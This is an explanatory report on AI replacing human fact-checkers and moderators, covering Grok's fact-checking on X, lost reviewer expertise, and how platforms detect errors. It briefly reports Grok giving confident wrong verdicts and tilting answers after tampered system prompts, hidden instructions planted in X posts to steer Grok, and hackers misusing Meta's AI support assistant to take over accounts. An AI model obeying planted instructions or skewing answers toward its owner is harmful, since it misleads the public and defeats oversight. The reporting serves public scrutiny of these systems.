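A user replies to a post, tags Grok and asks something like "is this true?" Grok receives the post, the question and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from its developer, Musk's xAI. It can search the web and X before it replies, and its replies are often shorter than 450 characters. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that half of the replies in early 2026 arrived within 59 seconds.

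A professional fact-checker would normally contact the person who made the claim and give a draft to an editor. If the published article turned out to be wrong, the organisation would correct it openly. Grok's answers go through none of these steps. When Grok models draft Community Notes, raters decide whether the public sees them, but nobody reviews Grok's replies to fact-checking requests before they are posted.

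Grok also writes a new answer for every request, so there is no single verdict to dispute or correct. Readers often can't trace how it reached an answer. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### Posts that nobody else checks

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Perplexity is an AI search company whose X account also answers users' questions. Demand continued into early 2026, when Wack and Warren's sample implies that Grok received about 8,000 requests a day containing one of just four English phrases, such as "is this true".

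Most of the posts that users asked Grok about would otherwise have gone unchecked on X. Wack and Warren looked for Community Notes on 29,294 such posts. Seven months later, 84% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% had one the public could see. Visible notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

Grok also confirms accurate posts, which other systems rarely do. Of the posts it rated either true or false, it rated 51% true. X's rules prevent Community Notes from showing notes that vouch for a post, and Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional organisations were "true". Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post therefore gets little help from either. However, the posts Grok rated true are accurate only if its ratings were correct. Fact-checkers with limited time also have good reason to concentrate on false claims.

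Grok's speed is of limited use because it answers only when someone asks. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months on X in 2025. Users who wanted a post verified typically asked about six hours after it appeared. Grok was still about 15 hours faster than the first helpful note, which took 21 hours, but many people would have seen the post before Grok replied.

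Few of them would have seen Grok's answer. The median reply had 44 views, so a correct reply mainly helps the person who asked.

### How often is Grok right?

In February 2026, Renault and colleagues reported that, on 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a September version with 188 posts, described by Wack and Warren, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

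The gap between Grok and the professionals therefore shrank from almost ten percentage points to between one and two. This suggests that Grok is nearly as good as one fact-checker rating a post alone, but a published fact-check is usually the work of more than one person. The fact-checkers also disagreed with each other, so their ratings are an imperfect measure of truth.

Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to software developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Even in 2025, therefore, the technology could be more accurate than that bot was.

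When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong.

Wack and Warren found more agreement in early 2026, when Perplexity supported 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But these percentages exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Two chatbots can also make the same mistake. In June 2025, Grok and Perplexity both wrongly confirmed that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran (Al-Monitor, 2025).

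### Answers during a war

Grok may do worse than these averages on breaking news, when few reliable reports exist. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) includes the case of an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies.

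Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed real damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so whether a user got the right one was partly luck. Some replies also cited words, such as "Gaza", that did not appear in the video.

Grok was more consistent about a false claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of its replies and found that it consistently told users it could not verify the claim.

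Grok made similar mistakes in 2026, after xAI released newer models. On 5 March, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Musk encouraged users to check any post with Grok. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes several wrong answers from that month. In one, Grok mistook a fire at Glasgow's Central Station for the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. These are individual examples, so they can't show whether mistakes had become rarer since 2025.

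A chatbot's wrong answer can be hard to correct. Grok misidentified a genuine video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users challenged the answer and supplied footage of the wildfire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, then told Grok to revise its answer in line with a Community Note. Grok repeated the mistake even then, which suggests that ordinary users had little chance of correcting an answer by replying to it.

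Calling a real image fake can also hurt the people who share it. In August 2025 Grok misidentified a new photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza as a 2018 picture of a child in Yemen. People then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph. Users challenged Grok, but it repeated the wrong answer the next day.

### The human work behind the answers

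Grok did better on the airport video once people had checked it. It began citing the Community Note almost as soon as the note appeared, and 67 of its replies used the note to reject the video, though a few still called the footage real.

The chatbot also uses the work of professional fact-checkers. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the 2026 war with Iran. Grok had mentioned the site 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). This count does not show how many of the answers were right.

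Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. But Grok's answers didn't always reflect the evidence that people had gathered. RTÉ describes one that attributed footage from the strike to a 2021 attack in Kabul.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a curated database of evidence as the most promising way to improve AI fact-checking. Fact-checkers could supply much of that evidence, but ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. ASL19 encourages them to check. Fact-checkers also have a reason to hesitate, since people who get the answer from a chatbot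 may never visit the site where the fact-check was published.

Grok can also repeat claims from draft Community Notes that raters have not approved. According to ThatsNonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025), Grok cited the unapproved draft about the Boston protest video as an actual Community Note and told users for days that MSNBC had broadcast old footage.

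Grok may be reducing the supply of notes it relies on. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and something else may have caused the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note, but that comparison would not show whether contributors were leaving the programme.

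### Do people believe the answers?

Grok's answers can change people's minds. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Telling readers that AI was involved may not change the effect much. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) report three experiments with 3,978 people in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when the label mentioned AI.

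An earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), was less encouraging. The chatbot identified 90% of false headlines, but its answers did not make readers better at judging headlines overall. A chatbot's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether it will help people.

Evidence is mixed on whether people accept a chatbot's answers regardless of party. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump. Labels attributed to AI reduced participants' engagement with false posts, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. The effects were small. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by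 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks once they knew that Grok had written them, but not when they knew that Perplexity had. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Even so, both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor the party that used it most.

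Asking a chatbot may also spare people some abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made directly with 50 made through Grok. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections had attracted a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. People who call on Grok may choose calmer arguments or word their replies more politely, which could explain part of the difference.

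### Who can change the answers, and who would know?

A change to Grok's system prompt can affect every answer at once, whereas a biased fact-checking organisation affects only its own verdicts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how such changes affected Grok's answers several times in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed the instruction on an employee who had thought it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

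On 14 May, Grok's answers on unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists and courts have disputed. One user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate got an answer only about South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt and bypassed the company's review process.

xAI announced three remedies, which VentureBeat quotes in full. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review.

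The first remedy failed within two months. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update that had accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of these instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, searched xAI's published prompts and found that this line had never appeared in them. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of relying on staff.

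The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation, because a small wording change would not make other companies' models praise Hitler. If he is right, part of the cause was in Grok's training, which people cannot see by reading a published prompt.

Also that month, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, although no instruction told it to. Users discovered this because they could see Grok's searches. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

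People outside xAI can influence the answers too. In February 2025 a user showed that posts on X containing hidden instructions and an unusual keyword could control Grok's reply to anyone who used that keyword. Ordinary false posts may also influence its replies, since Grok searches X for evidence.

Publishing system prompts is still useful when they are complete. After the July incident, xAI instructed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always assume bias in the media and on X, as The Decoder reported. That is a questionable rule for a fact-checker, but people could read it and object. xAI was more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. As of November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

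xAI has been less open about another AI product, the encyclopedia Grokipedia. It stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026 without an announcement, as DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported that August.

Users noticed the 2025 changes to Grok because the results were strange or because its reasoning and searches were visible. A subtler instruction, such as one to doubt a particular newspaper, could go unnoticed for much longer. Grok's answers on X are public, so researchers can collect and compare them, but most assistants on social media, including Meta AI on Instagram, answer each user privately.

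## What knowledge leaves with the reviewers?

Reviewers and fact-checkers know things that aren't in their rulebooks, such as what a new insult means locally and which colleague can settle a doubtful case. AI models can learn some of this from past decisions, but the records leave out the doubts and discussion behind those decisions, and they go out of date. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this knowledge the platforms have lost. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons and medicine, and only part of it applies to moderation.

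### Skills that people cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they keep their balance. People also recognise a friend at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of strangers. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to diagnose it at the bedside, with a teacher.

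Polanyi explains that a skilled person relies on many small clues while paying attention to the whole. A reviewer who recognises a threat may have relied on the tone, the speaker's history and an old joke between two accounts, but will probably cite the rule when asked for a reason. Written instructions can't fully replace the skill, because every definition eventually depends on pointing to examples, and learners have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common.

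Mackenzie and Spinardi, at the University of Edinburgh, asked what happens to such skills when an organisation stops using them. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they argued that the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. The textbook physics would survive, but the designers' practical skill would be lost if they died without training successors.

Their main evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original. Missing skill was only part of the reason, because, as Mackenzie and Spinardi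 acknowledge, producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a huge task.

They also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, which ran to as many as a million lines, had not removed the need for human judgement. The designers had an obvious interest in saying so, but only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country.

The United States had trouble relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in the 1990s and dismantled most of the plant, then decided in 2000 that it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production problems cost $69 million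 to fix, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

The agency responsible for the warheads disputed part of this account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted that the departures had made the work harder, but said the new material was at least as good as the old and denied having lost the recipe. However, TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a journal published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory as confirming that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank. GAO also blamed an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, so lost knowledge explains only some of the delay.

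### How far the comparison goes

These cases suggest that a company can keep its rulebook and archive and still struggle to do the work once the people who did it have left. GAO quotes a review of an earlier warhead programme that warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". A platform that expects to rehire reviewers if its AI performs poorly is making the same assumption.

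Moderation should be much easier to restart than bomb-making, though. Tens of thousands of people have worked as reviewers, and Catalan speakers are easier to find than warhead designers. Some of the work has moved to other countries, where people still do it. When some of Facebook's reviewers returned in the third quarter of 2020, Instagram's action against suicide and self-injury posts went back to about its earlier level. But those reviewers already knew their jobs and had been away for only months.

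Slang also changes, unlike the physics of a bomb, so much of what a reviewer knows about coded language will be useless in a few years, even if the reviewer stays. The more lasting loss is the people who notice the changes as they happen.

### What the rulebooks leave out

A policy can ban insults against a religious group, but it can't list every word and phrase that people use as one. In 2024 an investigation submitted 22 adverts to Meta, in English and four Indian languages, that insulted Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14 of them, and another three after minor changes. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, describes the case in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. It does not say whether software or people approved the adverts, so the case shows that the approval process failed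 but not whose knowledge was missing.

In a conflict, a reviewer may also need to know who a speaker is, who follows him and what happened the last time he called for a gathering. Sri Lanka shows what can happen when a company has almost nobody with that knowledge. In 2018, posts in Sinhala helped to organise attacks on Muslims that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. A consultancy that Meta hired to investigate found that Facebook had only two people reviewing posts in Sinhala. Local groups said the company had largely ignored their reports of inflammatory posts.

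That failure happened long before LLMs took over reviewing. For some languages, AI may be replacing very little knowledge, and even a mediocre model could be an improvement on two people. The loss is likely to be greater where there was a large team, such as the one Meta's contractor had in Barcelona for Spanish and Catalan.

Fact-checkers have a different kind of unwritten knowledge, such as who will answer the phone and whose denials have proved unreliable. A published fact-check gives the evidence they found but rarely describes the calls that produced nothing useful. Grok could repeat Factnameh's finding about the school in Minab, for instance, but it couldn't reliably trace such footage itself.

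Staff also need to know whom to ask inside the company, because a list of teams doesn't show who remembers why a rule has an exception. One of the Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian had lost such contacts when Meta disbanded whole teams. Another told the newspaper that reviewers were "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions and decisions about policy, as Harrison Dupré reports. Both accounts are anonymous, and neither shows how many decisions went wrong as a result.

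### How hard cases became rules

Reviewers also helped write the rules. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process on large platforms. Policy specialists draft a rule, then test and adjust it with moderators and outside experts. Moderators discuss the posts that don't fit the rule, and appeals reveal more of them.

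Facebook's treatment of Abdullah Öcalan shows how this process can correct a rule that gives an absurd result. Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK, has been in prison in Turkey since 1999. Facebook bans support for him and the PKK. A reviewer who applied that ban too literally would also remove posts from people who were only objecting to his prison conditions. In 2017, partly because of concern about those conditions, Facebook wrote internal guidance that allowed people to discuss them.

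Facebook then lost the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. It said the guidance was "inadvertently not transferred". In 2021 a moderator removed a post about Öcalan, judging it a call to support him and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed. Facebook discovered the omission only after the Oversight Board chose the case for review.

Both moderators in this case were people, and an LLM with the complete guidance might well have done better. Adding an exception to a model's instructions takes minutes, and it stays there when staff leave. But someone first had to notice in 2017 that the general rule was catching the wrong posts. If LLMs decide nine cases out of ten, far fewer people will come across such posts in their daily work.

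Meta says its own experts will continue to write the policies, and they will still learn of some problems through appeals. But they will hear less from the contractors who used to see thousands of ordinary posts a week.

### Can a model learn from past decisions?

Meta says its AI can already understand niche subcultures, regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. Its only example is a fake online shop, where the AI detected a real sporting goods retailer's logo combined with unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Detecting this is useful against fraud, but it requires no knowledge of slang or subcultures.

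Even so, a model could probably learn much of what reviewers know. Polanyi argued that people learn tacit skills from examples, and models learn from examples too. Software can now often do well at two of the skills he described, recognising faces and diagnosing disease, although nobody wrote down all the rules for them. A model trained on millions of decisions could learn that a word is an insult even if no policy mentions it. It could also combine the experience of thousands of reviewers and average out their individual mistakes, which would make it more accurate than a typical reviewer.

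According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. How much a model can learn from these decisions depends on what the company recorded about them. Meta has not published the format of its records. The table gives invented examples of what a record would leave out if it contained only the outcome.

| What happened | What the record contains |
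|---|---|
| A reviewer recognised an obvious threat | Removed as a threat |
| Two reviewers argued about a possible joke, then removed it | Removed as a threat |
| A reviewer ran out of time and guessed | Removed as a threat |
| Nobody reported the threat, so no reviewer saw it | Nothing |

A model trained on these records would treat the first three decisions as equally certain and learn nothing from the fourth post. The problem is common with hate speech because, as Tonneau and colleagues found, trained people often disagree about it. If a platform asks only one person about each post, it will record a firm answer even where another reviewer would have decided differently. The platform can preserve some of this doubt by recording several people's judgements of each post, but that multiplies the cost.

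Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers share. After 2018 Facebook's moderators worked without the guidance on Öcalan, and a model trained on their decisions would probably have learned to remove the same posts. TikTok's quotas would have produced many hurried decisions too, and a model can't identify which ones a reviewer would have changed with more time.

The records also age, but LLMs can often work out a new expression from its context, and a company can retrain a model or edit its instructions when usage changes. Neumann and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that AI "can only look backward" because it reflects how people used language in the past. Human reviewers also rely on what they have already seen.

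Reviewers live among people who use the language they review, and they may hear a new insult before it appears in a report. Once most of them are gone, the company also has fewer new human decisions to train on. It could train on the model's own decisions instead, but any mistakes in them would end up in the next model's training data.

Meta intends to keep some of this expertise. It says people will continue to train its models and monitor their performance, and it plans to strengthen a specialised in-house team that knows its standards well, but it hasn't said how large this team will be or which languages it will cover. Elsewhere, companies that pay people to label training data increasingly want specialists, and RMIT cites an Economist report that adverts for annotators with doctorates are now fairly common. Academic expertise may help a model with chemistry or law, but it is a poor substitute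 for knowing how local dealers advertise drugs.

### Can a written policy fill the gap?

If past decisions are incomplete, a platform can try to write down what is missing and give the model better instructions. Neumann and colleagues call this approach "policy-as-prompt", and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model designed for it.

Neumann and colleagues argue that such a policy cannot fully govern a model's decisions. One reason is that the model's developer may set its own instructions, which normally take priority over the platform's, so a platform's rule may not work as intended. Users can also hide instructions in their posts to manipulate the model.

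The argument about layers applies mainly to platforms that rent a model from another company. Meta is switching to Muse Spark, which it built, so it can control every layer and change the training. But it still can't tell from the training what the model will do with a post that the policy doesn't cover.

Replacing moderators with AI could also change the policy itself. Policy writers used to write for people, who could ask questions and object. When they write for a model, they may start choosing words that the model handles well. Neumann and colleagues warn that members of volunteer-run online communities could end up changing their rules to suit the AI. Moderators might also keep the exact instructions secret to make them harder to evade, so other members couldn't discuss them. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules would gradually lose the experience they need to improve them.

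Neumann and colleagues base these arguments on earlier research and did not test a moderation system. Available tests suggest that written policies help but have limits. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, detailed rules improved the models' scores, but two models left out many of the rules when explaining their decisions.

Human reviewers couldn't decide every case from the written policy either. When the policy didn't settle a case, they used their experience or asked a colleague, whereas a model falls back on patterns from its training. The model's answer may be better than a tired reviewer's, but the policy team can't rely on the model to explain what the policy left out.

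### Do the people who remain lose their skill?

Platforms still rely on people for the hardest cases, so it matters whether those people stay good at the work. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen.

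The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative drop of about a fifth. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to the AI's help and searched less carefully without it.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. The doctors were also busier in the second period, and rushed doctors may miss more. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would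 last.

Even if AI did cause the drop, moderators might respond differently. The Polish doctors continued to examine every patient, while a reviewer whose cases go to an LLM never sees most of them. Reviewers could lose their sense of what ordinary posts look like, which they need to recognise unusual ones. But reviewers who no longer have to get through 1,200 videos a day could also spend more time on difficult posts and become better at judging them.

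No published study appears to have tested moderators before and after AI took over part of their work. The amount of abuse on a platform is a poor substitute for such a test. According to APC, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms rose by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people after Musk's cuts at Twitter. But Musk had also let suspended users return and had called moderation censorship, so his choices about what to allow could explain much of the increase.

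A direct test would be fairly simple. A company could ask the same reviewers to judge posts without AI, once before the change and again a year later, and compare their answers with those of an expert panel. Meta may already have some of the data, because it compares each new model with its most experienced reviewers before launch. Those comparisons also give Meta a practical reason to check the reviewers, because if they became less accurate, a new model could beat them more easily without being better than the last one.

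## How would anyone notice that the replacement is wrong?

People usually notice a moderation mistake because someone complains or a colleague disagrees. Both checks weaken when AI makes the decision, decides the appeal and labels the posts used to measure the company's error rate, because a model that has misjudged a post once will probably misjudge it again. The best safeguard is an audit in which people judge a sample of posts afresh. About 3,050 human judgements are enough to estimate one overall error rate, but estimating a separate rate for each of ten rules in each of 50 languages would take about 1.5 million.

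### Five ways to catch a mistake

A second review catches slips, such as a reviewer misreading a word at the end of a shift. Meta has a system that can send one post to several reviewers, and the Oversight Board pressed the company to reduce wrongful removals by making better use of it, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a second reviewer can't catch a mistake that both reviewers share. For example, two moderators agreed that the post about Öcalan broke the rules, after Facebook had lost the guidance on such posts.

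Asking the same LLM several times can remove some random errors, because its answers vary a little between attempts, but it usually won't correct a misunderstanding of a dialect or a rule. The 2025 paper *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with simulated data and found that taking the majority of one LLM's repeated answers always gave a biased estimate of how common a category was. Estimates from two methods that added some human labels were off by no more than one percentage point on average.

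Disagreement between reviewers can reveal a problem even before anyone knows who is right. If two offices keep reaching different decisions about the same kind of joke, the rule is probably unclear, or one office knows something the other doesn't. A single model applying one policy produces no such disagreement. A company could run several models and look at the posts on which they differ, but that works only if the models make different mistakes.

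Appeals catch wrongful removals, but only when users know about the decision and think an appeal is worth the trouble. On YouTube in 2020, users appealed about 3% of removals. An appeal can also supply information that the first reviewer lacked, for example that an insult is a line from a song, and this can help even when an LLM decides the appeal. But if the model removed the post because it misinterpreted the language, it will probably reject the appeal for the same reason. The share of successful appeals would then fall, and the company could mistake this for better accuracy. Meta has promised that people will decide appeals against disabled accounts, but it hasn't promised this for every removed post.

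User reports catch missed violations only if someone who sees the post objects to it. Customers rarely report an advert for drugs they want to buy. Since January 2025 Meta has waited for a report before acting on lesser violations, so it now depends more on users to find them. AI can examine every report, including those an overworked team would never reach, but a model that found nothing wrong with a post the first time may well dismiss a report about it.

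Journalists, researchers and rights groups can notice patterns that no single user could see, such as a surge of account takedowns before an election. Their complaints become more valuable as the other checks weaken, because they don't depend on the company's model. But complaints only help if someone at the company can investigate them, and local groups in Sri Lanka got little response in 2018, even though people still did the reviewing then.

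### The Instagram account takeovers

A failure at Instagram in 2026 shows how long a fault can last before anyone stops it. Hackers took over accounts by misusing Meta's AI support assistant, which could help users recover their own. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) cites a filing in the US state of Maine that says the takeovers began around 17 April. Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hackers could reach private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

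The fault became public about six weeks later. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, wrote on Threads that her password seemed to have changed without her knowledge, and the news sites 404 Media and TechCrunch reported the hacks at the start of June. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggested the weakness had existed for several months. If Meta's own monitoring detected the fault before it became public, that did not stop the takeovers.

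A takeover may have been hard to notice partly because it looked like a successful support request, in which someone asked the assistant for help with an account and then got into it. The real owner had also lost the account they would normally use to complain.

After the story became public, Meta disabled the assistant, removed the code that had let it reset accounts, and told affected users to reset their passwords. It also began checking its other chatbots for similar faults. According to Meta, the AI tool had worked as intended, and the bug was in separate code that failed to make a necessary check. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI judgement, but better evidence that a company needs a way to notice when an automated system is running smoothly while doing the wrong thing thousands of times.

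In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely blames the failure on Meta's layoffs and its decision to move engineers with critical knowledge into labelling data for AI. The layoffs came on 20 May, a month after the takeovers began, so the dates don't fit them as the original cause. Losing experienced engineers could still have delayed the discovery or repair of the failure.

### Posts that nobody examines

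A company can learn whether a decision was right only if someone examines the post. Appeals and reports cover a small and unusual share of decisions, so a company that relies on them knows almost nothing about the rest. Its numbers can even improve when the system gets worse, because if a model fails to recognise a new kind of scam, the company will record fewer scams.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used detectors to search conversations between people and chatbots for mistreatment. Its author then read 29 messages in which the detectors had found none and identified four (14%) that did contain mistreatment, which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The sample was tiny and not random, and even its nominal confidence interval ran from 5.5% to 30.6%.

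Meta checks its decisions in two ways. To measure wrongful removals, it estimates precision, the share of its actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (updated December 2025), people label samples of the posts the company has acted against. Two people may judge the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about nine in every hundred actions on Facebook and eight on Instagram were wrong.

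The same problem looks much smaller as a share of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

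Precision covers only posts that Meta acted on, so it leaves out missed violations. To account for those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break a rule. Facebook (2019) explained that when people see harmful posts, it is mainly because nobody detected or reported them, rather than because removal was slow. A random sample can include these undetected and unreported posts.

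Both measures are useful, and many platforms publish less. But Meta gives one precision figure for each platform, covering decisions by software and by people in all languages. An outsider can't use it to find out whether LLMs do worse in Tagalog or on satire.

### When AI supplies the labels

These estimates depend on who labels the samples. At the end of 2025, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples. This change in labelling had raised the estimate by about half, with no known change in what users saw.

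In the same report, from March 2026, Meta announced that AI would help to measure prevalence from its next reports. In the next report, nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in six months, and Meta credited LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. Meta may be right, but it had probably also changed how it measured prevalence over the same months. If similar models both remove nudity and label the samples, any image that neither recognises will stay on the platform and be left out of the statistics.

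Meta could settle the matter by having people label part of each new sample under the old procedure and publishing both results for comparison.

Sudden failures are easier to notice than constant ones. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, and Meta reported it. A model that has misread one dialect since it was introduced produces no such increase.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

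A company could use a second model to check the first, but this helps less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose three models each get 10% of posts wrong. A majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% of posts if their mistakes are unrelated, but still on 10% if all three fail on the same posts. For this reason, the system for detecting harmful German posts described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) was meant to combine LLMs whose errors were independent.

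Tests on other subjects suggest such independence is hard to find. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model to trust.

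The overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found overlap in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

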